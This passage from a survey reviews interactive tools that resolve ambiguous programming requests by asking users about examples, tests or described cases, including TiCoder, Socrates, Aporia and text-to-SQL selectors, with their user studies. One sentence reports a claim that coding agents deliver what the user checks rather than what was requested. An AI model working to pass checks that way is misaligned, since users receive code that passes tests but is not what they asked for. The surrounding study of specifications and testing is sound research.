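Some newer systems have a language model do the calculation. *DPC* (Li, Hei and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a small database on which the two leading queries give different results. The model then writes a Python program to answer the request on that database, and DPC keeps the query whose output is closer to the program's. With five candidates from GPT-5 on BIRD, a harder collection than Spider, DPC chose a correct query 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for a random choice. Coverage was 56.4 per cent.

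Models also make mistakes on tiny tables. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, gave a model tables describing two clients and asked which of them owned a credit card and had a loan. The model wrongly included the second client in 23 or 35 per cent of its attempts, depending on the table format. Kikot and colleagues call such errors the bottleneck of their method and take a majority vote over three attempts to reduce them.

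Their databases have one advantage over APEL's. Each consists of a few rows taken from the real database instead of newly generated ones, so it keeps the real data's unstated rules. In one case, two queries differed only in whether they looked for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia". The real data contained only "east Bohemia", so two real rows, one for an account and one for its district, were enough to show which query was right. An invented database could contain both spellings, which would leave the judge with a meaningless question.

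Other systems also question the user, but about the query instead of its output. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by expected information gain, as APEL does. Its example is a request for employees "who joined after 2020 in sales", with four candidate queries of probability 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Asking whether to include marketing would separate one of the less likely candidates from the rest and gain 0.72 bits. Asking about the date divides the probability 0.6 to 0.4 and, by the same formula, gains 0.97 bits. The system might therefore ask whether the user means "> 2020 or ≥ 2020", which the user can answer without calculation but only by reading the symbols correctly. APEL could instead show an employee who joined in June 2020 and ask whether they belong in the result.

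*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) also chooses questions by expected information gain, and lets users filter candidate queries by their features. In a study with twelve people, the system helped participants notice readings of a request that they hadn't anticipated. *AmbiSQL* (2025) asks about ambiguities over several rounds before any SQL is written. *ARCS* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, and adds sliders for values that have no short list of options. A slider suits a request for "recent" orders, because the user may want any number of days and a few candidates could easily miss the right one.

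None of these newer systems has a person choose the right answer on a small generated database, so APEL's results with people still rest on a model from 2021. Such choices may now improve accuracy less. On Spider, Li and colleagues found that a random choice among five GPT-5 candidates was right 71.9 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five was right 76.6 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge would have added less than five points. But those scores depend on Spider's own queries being correct, and Zhong and colleagues rejected a quarter of the ones they checked. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also reports widespread errors in the subset of BIRD that Li and colleagues used.

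## Python functions: approving or rejecting generated tests

APEL's annotators had to work out what a query should return. With TiCoder, a Microsoft Research system for ordinary program code, users only have to judge a proposed answer. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. It shows an input with one proposed output, and the user says whether that output is right. Programmers call such a pair a test, and they can keep it and rerun it whenever the code changes. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) later tried out TiCoder with people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

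### Choosing the most divisive test

The user supplies a function's name, its arguments and a description in English. A language model then writes candidate programs and, separately, candidate tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly.

The user can answer "pass", "fail" or "undefined" for each test. "Pass" means that a correct program should pass the test, so TiCoder drops every program that fails it. "Fail" means that a correct program should fail the test, so TiCoder drops every program that passes it. "Undefined" is for questions without a proper answer, such as what a square-root function should return for −4, and removes no programs. After a fixed number of questions, TiCoder gives the user the tests they approved and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the model's tests they pass.

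If $a$ programs pass a test $t$ and $b$ fail it, its score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)},$$

or 0 if no program does either. For ten programs:

| Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score | Removed by "pass" | Removed by "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The even split removes five programs whether the user approves or rejects the test. If exactly one of the ten programs is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the user has an 80% chance of approving the second test. That test therefore removes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 programs on average, and the third removes none. TiCoder asks about the third test last, but if all ten programs share a mistake, that test could be the most useful, because a "fail" would show that all ten are wrong.

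The score also ignores programs that crash. In one task about counting zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and asking the question achieved nothing.

Both papers illustrate the questions with the same example. A user wants a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. This user wants exactly two sequences, so they say no, and TiCoder discards every program that allows three. TiCoder then asks about "aa_bb", and the user says yes. The description fits either answer about "aa_bb_cc", and the user may not have noticed the ambiguity until TiCoder asked.

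### Differences that never come up

A computer can find a string that distinguishes two regular expressions whenever one exists, but no procedure can do the same for Python functions. For any program P, we can write one function that returns 0 immediately and another that runs P and then returns 0. These functions behave differently only if P never finishes. A procedure that could detect every difference between functions could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

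TiCoder therefore relies on the model for its inputs. If two programs differ only on inputs that the model doesn't generate, the user never sees the difference.

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, measured how often models write tests that cannot distinguish between two readings of a task. Each of 40 short programming tasks left one decision open, such as what a function for the volume of a sphere should do with a negative radius. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 42.7 per cent of the sets contained no test that could separate the two readings. Another task asked for the smallest number in a list without saying whether the function may reorder the list. When Mitsui asked for an input that would settle this, models would suggest `smallest_num([3,1,2])`, which returns 1 whether or not the function reorders the list.

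Even a good input is useless if the candidate programs all treat it alike. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), Richter and Papadakis found that models given an ambiguous description tend to write programs for the same reading repeatedly rather than for several. According to Mitsui, they found that the model settled on a wrong reading in 10 to 16 per cent of tasks from MBPP, a collection that TiCoder's developers also used. In such cases every test scores 0, so TiCoder has no basis for ranking the test that would expose the mistake above the others.

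Mitsui's remedy is to create the disagreement on purpose. The model first lists the points the request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only there, and the system keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. For the sphere, a radius of −2 works, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. With two recent models, the method produced an input that isolated the intended decision in 34 and 36 of the 40 tasks. Mitsui didn't run a user study or test TiCoder itself, so we don't know whether the method asks better questions in practice. It could also ask too many, since a model can list many open points that the user doesn't care about.

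### Fifteen programmers, three assistants

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. (In a 2026 article, Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the paper lists nine of them as working in academia.) Each person did three tasks, with a different assistant for each:

- **No tests:** the assistant showed five programs in random order.
- **Judging:** the person first judged two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.
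- **Supplying:** the person saw the same two inputs without outputs and had to write the outputs themselves. The assistant then removed programs in the same way.

In every condition, participants ended each task by picking the correct program from a set of five or saying that there was none. Each set contained one correct program and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants had 15 minutes per task and could run the programs but not edit them. The three tasks were the underscore function, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list (counting from 0), and finding the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers.

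| Average | No tests | Judging | Supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks correct | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

People who judged tests did significantly better than people who had none (p = .001). Those who supplied outputs also did better, but not significantly. Both groups reported a significantly lower cognitive load, a sum of ratings for things like mental demand and stress. The differences in time and confidence weren't significant. Unlike the PICK studies, this one corrected for multiple comparisons.

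Reading five similar programs is hard. Three people without generated tests got the underscore task wrong, and each chose a different faulty program. One hadn't run any of the programs. The other two had written their own tests but hadn't found an input that revealed the fault.

The study's design favored the judging condition, though. Fakhoury and colleagues picked tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and made sure that each test would catch one or two of the five programs. Someone who judged both tests correctly had only three or four programs left, so even a random choice would have succeeded more often. That can't explain a rise from 0.40 to 0.84. But because the tasks and tests were selected this way, the study shows how much good tests can help, not how often a model writes them.

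The researchers also rewrote the underscore description to say "two sequences of lowercase letters joined with a single underscore", which removed the ambiguity that the "aa_bb_cc" question was supposed to settle. As in the PICK studies, participants were matching programs to a clear description.

### Judging an output and supplying one

The last two conditions put recognition and generation side by side in one tool, with the same inputs and the same programs. The clearest contrast comes from one test in the missing-number task:

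`find_First_Missing([1,2,4,6]) == 0`

Everyone who saw this test in full correctly approved it. When the assistant hid the 0, half of the participants wrote 0 and half wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. The description says to start from 0, but a person can forget this when they see a list that begins with 1. Seeing the 0 probably reminded the participants who were shown the full test.

Showing people the wrong output would be more revealing. Someone who would have wrongly written 3 might well approve a test that ends in `== 3`, and Fakhoury and colleagues say that people might not catch this. If they don't, people who judge tests do well only when the model's output is right.

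The underscore task provides some evidence against this worry. Both of its tests had wrong outputs. One gave true as the output for "Hello_world", and everyone who judged that test rejected it. But a capital H is easier to notice than the phrase "starting from 0". The function can also return only true or false, so rejecting one answer is the same as supplying the other.

The paper doesn't report the overall gap between 0.84 and 0.64 as significant. With 15 people, it amounts to about three of them. In the product task, everyone in the judging condition picked the right program. Two people in the supplying condition picked the wrong one after getting both outputs right, so mistakes in writing outputs can't explain their failures. The study's evidence that judging is more accurate than supplying therefore comes mostly from one list of four numbers.

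Judging also works for more kinds of tests than supplying outputs does. Some tests perform several operations on an object and then check a condition, which a user may find hard to write but easy to approve. However, supplying the correct output gives more information than rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting 3 rules out only the programs that return 3, while writing 0 rules out every program that returns anything else.

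### The test with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 591 short Python problems, 427 from MBPP and 164 from the HumanEval collection. Four models, all from 2023 or earlier, each wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. A simulated user answered the questions by using the reference solution and never made a mistake. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reference solution also settles questions that a real user might find ambiguous.

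With a version of Codex on MBPP, a program picked at random from the 100 was right 48 per cent of the time. The program that TiCoder ranked first was right 68 per cent of the time after one judgment and 82 per cent after five. Coverage was 90 per cent. When the simulated user also supplied the right output after rejecting a test, the top-ranked program was right 74 per cent of the time after one question and 87 per cent after five.

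The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions, which appears to be wrong. The introduction gives 45.73, and the results section gives 38.43 for the variant in which the user supplies outputs. Averaging the eight results in the paper's table (four models on two collections) gives a gain of 38.2 points for that variant and 33.0 when the user only judges tests. These gains are still large, but some of the improvement may come from the ranking instead of the user's answers, because the baseline is a program picked at random.

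For the simulated user, supplying outputs always worked better than judging, by up to about eight points, but the 15 programmers did better when judging. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so it loses nothing by giving more information, whereas a real user who writes 3 instead of 0 removes the correct program. TiCoder drops a candidate after one conflict, while PICK waits for a second.

GPT-4 solved 67.1 per cent of the MBPP problems from their descriptions, and 80.9 per cent when the prompt also included all of a problem's tests. TiCoder reached 81.6 per cent with one simulated judgment. This may be because TiCoder runs the tests and removes any program that fails one the user has approved, while GPT-4 can still write a program that fails a test in its prompt.

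### Intent formalization

Lahiri's 2026 article makes TiCoder the first step in a larger research programme, which he calls intent formalization. The aim is to translate informal requests automatically into specifications that a computer can check. He arranges these by how much they cover:

1. **Tests** fix the output for particular inputs.
2. **Code contracts** are conditions that the program checks while it runs, on whatever input it gets.
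3. **Logical contracts** are conditions that a separate program, a verifier, tries to prove for every possible input.
4. **Domain-specific languages** are small notations for one kind of problem. A specification in one of them can be complete enough for a computer to generate the code from it.

The levels can support each other. For example, tests can be used to grade a contract. A contract is sound with respect to a set of correct tests if it accepts all of their outputs. Its completeness is measured by changing those outputs and counting how many of the changed ones it rejects.

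Lahiri's request to remove duplicates shows why this is worth doing. Suppose the user wants 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 3, 4. Lahiri gives a contract with two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The right output satisfies both, and deleting the 4 violates the second. But 4, 3, 1 also satisfies both, and so does 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate, even though Lahiri presents the contract as capturing the user's intent. A person who saw 1, 1, 3, 4 as the result of removing duplicates would surely object.

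Lahiri considers this kind of checking the central difficulty, because only the user knows what the specification should say. He wants automatic measures to do as much of the checking as possible, so that the user answers only the few questions that matter most. TiCoder's score is an early attempt at this, but it needs a large sample of candidate programs, and sampling takes a lot of computation when the code is long or spans several functions. Lahiri also notes that the research so far concerns small, self-contained functions. Most programmers spend their time changing existing code, where they might ask for a change such as "add caching" and also want the old behaviour kept.

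### Tests for coding agents

Coding agents now write whole features across many files, which need more tests than a user can judge. Some agents don't ask the user to judge any. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes one that writes tests before the code, then revises both based on the test results. This can catch code that contradicts the agent's understanding of the request, but not a mistake in that understanding.

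*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the user involved by asking yes-or-no questions. For example, Aporia might ask a programmer building a website for conference papers whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. It saves each answer in a list of decisions and has a model turn the answer into tests that the agent's code must pass.

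Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that used the same model. They then described the rules the code followed, without looking at it. With Aporia, 4.7 per cent of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 per cent for Claude Code. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code.

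The tests themselves seem to have contributed little to this. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests, and one found it hard to verify whether a test was correct. Participants rated the tests 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness and the list of decisions 4.4. Kasibatla and colleagues had put a short summary of the input and output above each test, but participants often overlooked these too. So users often approved a sentence without checking whether the model had translated it correctly into tests.

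TiCoder avoids this by having the user judge one short test at a time, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole application. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing a few targeted questions with having users approve every test, to see how many interruptions are worthwhile.

### What approved tests leave unspecified

An approved test specifies what a function does on one input. After the user has approved "aa_bb" and rejected "aa_bb_cc", a program that also accepts "Aa_bb" is still consistent with both answers. As with judged strings, more tests narrow the possibilities but never determine the output for every input.

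TiCoder can even lose information the user has given it. In the underscore example, the user's "no" to "aa_bb_cc" resolves the ambiguity, but the final output includes only the approved test for "aa_bb". If an agent later rewrites the function to allow three sequences, the saved test will still pass. For a function that returns true or false, the tool could easily fix this by saving the rejected test with the opposite answer. For other functions, the user would have to supply the correct output. An "undefined" response isn't saved as a test either.

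Many tests also check only the value a function returns. They don't show whether `smallest_num` has reordered the caller's list, how long a function takes, or whether it is secure.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed some requirements from the descriptions of 49 programming problems and kept hidden tests for those requirements. Two models passed over 92 per cent of the visible tests but violated the hidden requirements in 54.5 and 63.5 per cent of the problems. The models had no way of knowing what the researchers had removed, so these rates are weak evidence of how good the models are, but they show that a program can pass nearly all its tests and still not be what the user wanted. Agents that work towards a set of tests may make this worse. *Building to the Test* (2026) argues that coding agents deliver what the user checks instead of what the user requested.

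Mitsui proposes saving a record of each test's input, the result the user chose and a sentence naming the question that choice settled, such as how to treat a negative radius. When Mitsui gave models such records along with a request, the resulting programs gave the chosen result on the recorded input in all 210 attempts. On other inputs, programs written from the records never did worse than those written from a rule in plain English, but they did no better than those written from an English rule that said exactly which cases it covered.

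## Describing behaviour in words instead of showing examples

Answering one question in words can settle many cases, while judging a string or approving a test settles only one. For example, one answer about whether a date checker should accept dates that aren't in the calendar would settle all seven such dates that the day-first expression accepts.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, present Socrates, a system that asks questions of this kind. It describes a class of inputs and offers usually three or four descriptions of what the program might do with them, and the user picks one. As in PICK, a computer first works out where the candidates differ, so every question distinguishes between some of them.

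### Blurring every face but Alice's

In the paper's main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo by hand to show what she means. In that photo she is blonde, smiling and furthest to the left, and nobody else is blonde or smiling. The system therefore can't determine whether to spare Alice, smiling people, blonde people or whoever is on the left.

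Earlier systems would choose another photo from the collection for Alice to edit. The photo that best separates the programs may be a crowd scene, which takes a long time to edit and invites mistakes. Socrates instead describes a photo that needn't exist. It contains three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not on the far left
- Person X, who is smiling and on the far left but not blonde
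- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left

Socrates then asks which of them should stay unblurred.

| Program | Faces it leaves clear | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone but Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone but the person on the far left | X | None of the above |

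Alice picks the first answer, and this single step leaves only the right program. Otherwise, she might have needed several edited photos to identify it.

The last answer stands for the fourth program, so a user can't use it to say that no candidate gave the right output, which is what "none" means in APEL. A user who wanted all three faces clear would have to choose "None of the above", and Socrates would then keep a program that blurs Alice.

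### Preconditions, postconditions and disambiguation power

The description of the photo is a precondition, which is a condition on a program's input. Each answer is a postcondition, which is a condition on its output. Computer scientists combine the two in a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare:

$$\{\phi\}\;P\;\{\psi\}$$

The triple $\{\phi\}\,P\,\{\psi\}$ means that whenever the input of program $P$ satisfies the precondition $\phi$, the output satisfies the postcondition $\psi$. A Socrates question consists of one precondition $\phi$ and several postconditions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k$. Every candidate program $P$ must satisfy exactly one of the triples $\{\phi\}\,P\,\{\psi_i\}$. When the user picks $\psi_i$, Socrates drops the candidates that don't satisfy $\{\phi\}\,P\,\{\psi_i\}$.

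Let $H$ be the set of remaining candidates and $H_{\phi,i}$ the ones that fit answer $i$. The disambiguation power of a question $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{DP}(Q) = 1 - \max_i \frac{|H_{\phi,i}|}{|H|},$$

the share of candidates that the user is sure to eliminate, whichever answer they pick. With Alice's four programs it is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If twelve programs fell into groups of nine, one, one and one, it would be only 0.25. APEL's information gain averages over the possible answers, while disambiguation power looks only at the least helpful one.

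A question that divides the candidates perfectly may be too long to follow. Barnaby and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for length, aiming to maximise

$$\mathrm{DP}(Q) - \lambda \cdot C(Q),$$

where $C(Q)$ measures the complexity of the question's formulas, for example by counting their basic conditions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Solving this directly would take too long, so Socrates builds a question in stages:

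1. For each pair of programs, it works out conditions under which their outputs are certain to differ.
2. It combines these into a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible without getting too long.
3. It groups the programs by what they do under that precondition, and merges the groups until there are only a few, of similar size.
4. For each group, it finds the shortest postcondition that fits all the programs in the group and none of the others.
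5. A language model, GPT-4o, puts the result into English.

When the researchers accepted any precondition that separated two programs, instead of choosing the best one, the preconditions became a third shorter but users would have needed twice as many questions. When they left out the search for short postconditions, the answers became almost three times as long.

### Answers that leave out the arithmetic

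In another of the paper's examples, three programs add up the first two columns of a table. One keeps every row, one first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and one first removes rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a two-row table whose first column contains −1 and 0, and offers three answers: the output has two rows, it has one row beginning with 0, or it has one row beginning with −1.

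This description is almost a concrete example, because it leaves only the second column open and so covers tables that differ only in that column. But the answers don't include the sums. The programs all add in the same way, so the user doesn't need to add anything, whereas APEL's annotators could not skip such calculations.

The case for describing behaviour in words is stronger for photos. A computer can build a string or a small table that meets a given condition, but Barnaby and colleagues say no efficient and reliable method exists for making a photo that meets one. A system that needs real photos is limited to the ones it has, and it may not have one that shows a blonde person who isn't smiling beside a smiling person who isn't blonde.

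An answer about a class of inputs can also cover infinitely many of them, which judgments of single cases cannot. An earlier system by Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav (2017) used this by showing people "abstract examples", patterns that each stand for many inputs and their outputs. The user either accepted a pattern or gave a counterexample. Once the accepted patterns covered every possible input, the program was certain to be right. But the user had to understand the patterns and come up with the counterexamples, work that generated examples are supposed to save.

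### The test on 157 tasks

Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with three earlier systems on 157 tasks: 80 on transforming tables, 15 on JSON (a text format for nested data), 37 on editing batches of photos and 25 on searching for photos. Each task began with two finished examples and a set of programs that fitted them. A simulated user answered every question correctly. They ran the whole comparison five times with different starting examples.

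Socrates found the right program every time. On the table and JSON tasks, SampleSy found it 77.5 per cent of the time and LearnSy 76.2 per cent. On the photo tasks, SmartLabel found it 85.5 per cent of the time.

The experiment's design makes the perfect score less surprising. Barnaby and colleagues prove that Socrates ends with the right program, or one equivalent to it, if that program is among the candidates and the user makes no mistakes, and the experiment guaranteed both conditions. The proof also assumes that the system can analyse the programs fully. In practice, Socrates follows loops for only a limited number of steps, so the researchers checked its final programs by hand. The test therefore shows that the method works as designed when the right program is always among the candidates, but it doesn't measure how often a model would supply that program.

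The earlier systems failed mainly because each took its questions from a fixed set of inputs, on average 75 tables or 375 pieces of JSON. They stopped when the remaining programs agreed on every input in the set, and returned one of those programs at random. For instance, if no table in the set had an empty cell, two programs that differ only on tables with empty cells would look identical. SmartLabel also failed in a few cases because its image recognition was wrong.

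This weakness comes from the fixed set, not from asking about single examples. PICK also uses single strings, but it isn't limited to a fixed set. The comparison also requires more of the earlier systems than their designers promised. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), the paper on SmartLabel, guarantees only that the program behaves correctly on the given images. That may be all Alice needs if she only wants to blur the photos she already has.

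Socrates also took longer to finish on JSON, where it asked an average of 5.6 questions per task. SampleSy asked 2.6 but found the right program less than two-thirds of the time.

### Eighteen students

Barnaby and colleagues then tested both kinds of system with 18 computer science students. Each student worked in three of the four domains and did two tasks in each, one with Socrates and one with SampleSy or SmartLabel. For each task, they read a short description, saw an example and answered the system's questions.

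| Domain | Correct, choosing (%) | Correct, labelling (%) | Seconds, choosing | Seconds, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Photo editing | 88.2 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3 | 57.8 | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| All | 88.5 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is highly significant (p < .001). The difference in time is significant only for tables.

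Guessing explains little of the gap. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 88.5 per cent would mean they knew it 83 per cent of the time with three answers to choose from, or 85 per cent with four. Both figures are still far above 64.1.

The tasks people did in the labelling condition probably explain more. The appendix to the extended version of *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes these tasks and some typical mistakes. For tables, people typed out the whole output, and the most common mistake was a wrong number, such as a count of 2 that should have been 3. For JSON, they wrote nested text by hand. For photos, they picked out objects using a legend. In one photo, the image recogniser had missed two bicycles, and the one that mattered was out of focus and half hidden in the background.

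The study can't isolate the effect of using words instead of examples, because its two conditions also differ in whether people choose an answer or produce one. Fakhoury and colleagues made a similar comparison between choosing and producing when TiCoder's users either judged a test or wrote its output. No participant in this study saw a concrete table and picked the right output from a list, as APEL's annotators did, or accepted or rejected one, as PICK's users do. Those methods also spare people the typing, so a third condition of that kind would have shown how much the descriptions themselves contributed.

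One of the JSON mistakes may not have been a mistake. The task was to build a list linking each object's name to its identification number, but one object had no number. The reference program gives it the value `null`, meaning "nothing", while the student left the object out. The part of the instructions printed in the paper doesn't cover this case, and many real users would want the object left out. This counted as an error in the experiment. Someone choosing from a list of options might have seen that `null` was a possibility, much as seeing the 0 seems to have helped people in TiCoder's missing-number task.

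Another explanation for the photo results is that a description states that Person Y is blonde and isn't smiling, so users don't have to work this out from a picture. This makes the question easier, but it also hides a source of error, because the finished program has to work on real photos with an image recogniser that fails to detect half-hidden bicycles. A user may notice such failures before relying on the program when editing real photos, but not when answering questions about imaginary ones.

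The paper reports how many answers were right, not how many students ended up with the right program. Socrates drops a program after a single conflicting answer, so one mistake can eliminate the right program. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88.5 per cent of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 61 per cent of the time.

### Putting the question into English

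Socrates generates its questions in logic, where it can prove that the answers exclude each other. But the user sees only GPT-4o's English translation, which nothing checks. Barnaby and colleagues acknowledge that a bad translation could lead someone to the wrong answer, but they consider the risk negligible because the questions use a small vocabulary of simple conditions, such as whether a face is smiling. Their experiments with a simulated user couldn't test this, since it answered correctly however the question was worded.

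*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett et al., 2024) found that leading models at the time didn't reliably preserve meaning when they translated formulas into English and back. In the paper's example, "Every human drinks coffee but some are not dependent on it", a model might drop the condition that those not dependent on coffee are human, so that a chair would make the second half true. Newer models are surely better at this, and Socrates's questions are simpler than many of the test formulas.

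Their test could also serve as a safeguard. A model translates a formula into English, then translates the English back without seeing the original. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. A bad translation passes only if a second mistake cancels the first. Socrates already uses a solver, so it could run this check on each question before showing it.

The check wouldn't catch words that people and models read differently. A model may translate the temporal operator U as "until" and then translate "until" back into U. The formulas match, but U requires the second event to happen, and the user may read "until" in its everyday sense, which doesn't. Asking the user to judge a trace without the second event would raise the question without using the word.

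### Clarifying questions before writing Lean

Socrates computes what to ask, but a language model can also generate questions by itself. Allaham and colleagues tested whether such questions lead to better specifications in Lean. For each of the 189 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated questions for a simulated developer about decisions the task description left open. The limit was three questions in one condition and ten in another, where the model usually stopped at about seven. It then wrote a fuller description in English, which one of four models turned into Lean.

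Claude Sonnet 4.6 also played the developer. In that role, it had the correct specification, the reference program and the tests, and it answered in up to three sentences without quoting any Lean. The table shows the percentage of specifications that were correct.

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
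| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, though the gains with GPT-5.6 come close (p = .065 and .073). They are also net changes. With up to three questions, GPT-5.6 got 24 tasks right that it had previously got wrong, but got 12 wrong that it had previously got right. On the harder tasks, ten questions raised its score from 42.0 to 50.6 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 51.9 to 39.5 per cent. The dialogues were different for each model, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 made better use of the same answers.

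The extra information made the specifications worse, mostly in their postconditions, even though it came from someone who knew the correct answer. With up to ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 19 fewer postconditions that passed the checks for excluding wrong outputs, and 15 fewer that passed the checks for allowing right ones. This is probably partly because the fuller descriptions were harder to express in valid Lean. Without questions, 162 of the model's specifications compiled, compared with only 145 with them. Among those that compiled, the share that were right rose slightly, from 70 to 73 per cent, but this may be because the harder ones no longer compiled.

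Other postconditions compiled but no longer specified the right result. In one task, GPT-5.6 first defined the result exactly, as the input list with certain elements filtered out. After the dialogue, it replaced this definition with separate conditions about which elements the result contains and whether it is a sublist of the input. Conditions like these can easily accept wrong results. For example, if the program should keep the even numbers in [2, 2, 3], the right result is [2, 2], but [2] also contains every even number in the input and is a sublist of it.

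The gains also need scrutiny. In one task, the program should return the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. The first specification allowed any result within a narrow range, so for 1 and 0 it accepted 1 as well as the correct answer, 0. The model generated a question about whether the result should lie in a range or equal an exact division. The developer chose exact division, and the new specification was correct.

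In another task, the program should return the longest beginning that two lists of characters share. The first specification was already correct, but it counted as a failure because the automatic checker couldn't confirm some of the test cases. The model asked the developer, "How many conjuncts should the postcondition have, and what is each one?" (Conjuncts are conditions joined by "and".) The developer listed five, and the checker could handle the resulting specification. This change counts as a gain, although the specification's meaning hadn't improved. Most users couldn't have answered the question either, because someone who needs help writing Lean is unlikely to know how many conjuncts to ask for.

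Asking questions in words has worked better elsewhere. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) reports that it improved model-written code on all three collections of tasks the paper used. Having the model write out the requirements before coding helped even when nobody answered any questions, and answers helped further. Code doesn't have to go through Lean, which may partly explain the difference.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that makes worded questions more like distinguishing examples. It uses evidence from running programs to find which open choices change what the code does, and limits the questions to those. This should prevent questions about the number of conjuncts, because two equivalent specifications behave alike. The method's effect on developers' effort has not yet been tested.

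### A described class or a single case

The question about averages would have worked as an example: "For 1 and 0, should the result be 0 or 1?" A user could answer this without knowing what a range or an exact division means in a specification. When a small case shows the difference and its output is easy to judge, describing a whole class of cases has little benefit and makes the user think more abstractly.

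Descriptions are better than examples when only one feature of a crowded photo or a table full of sums matters. They are also better when the candidates differ on many inputs for the same reason, as with the seven days that don't exist. With a description, you can also ask the user about an input that nobody has and no program can make.

But an answer about a whole class of requests also covers cases that the user didn't think of. Suppose an administrator forgets that a teaching assistant can also be a student on the course. Wrongly approving one such assistant's request affects only that request, but approving requests from all teaching assistants repeats the mistake for everyone in the same position, and can eliminate the policy that makes the right exception. Showing the administrator a request from an assistant who is visibly enrolled on the course would draw attention to the problem.

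Words can be unclear even when the user thinks of everything. Barnaby and colleagues open their paper with a sample question about a table that has several rows for the same user. Should the program return one row per user, one row per combination of user and date, or one row per original record? If nobody has more than one row on the same day, the last two answers describe the same output, and someone who pictures such a table won't know which to choose. (By Socrates's own rules, the precondition would have to exclude such tables, because the answers must differ on every input in the class.)

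Showing a small table alongside the question would solve this. Suppose the table has two rows for Ann on 1 May and one for Ann on 2 May. The first answer gives one row, the second gives two and the third gives three. The user can count the rows to check what each answer means, and can still read in words which rule they are choosing.

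## When people's standard changes as they judge

PICK, APEL, TiCoder and Socrates work best when the user judges by a stable standard. But some users, like the one deciding about the Caribbean, form or change their standard while they judge.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers change their rules in this way. The developers were using EvalGen, a tool for people who run one prompt on many inputs and can't read every output. They need automatic checks, and EvalGen helps to write them:

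1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, such as a limit on length. The developer can edit them, delete them or add others.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. Some are Python functions, and others are instructions for a model that acts as a grader.
3. Meanwhile, the developer gives real outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
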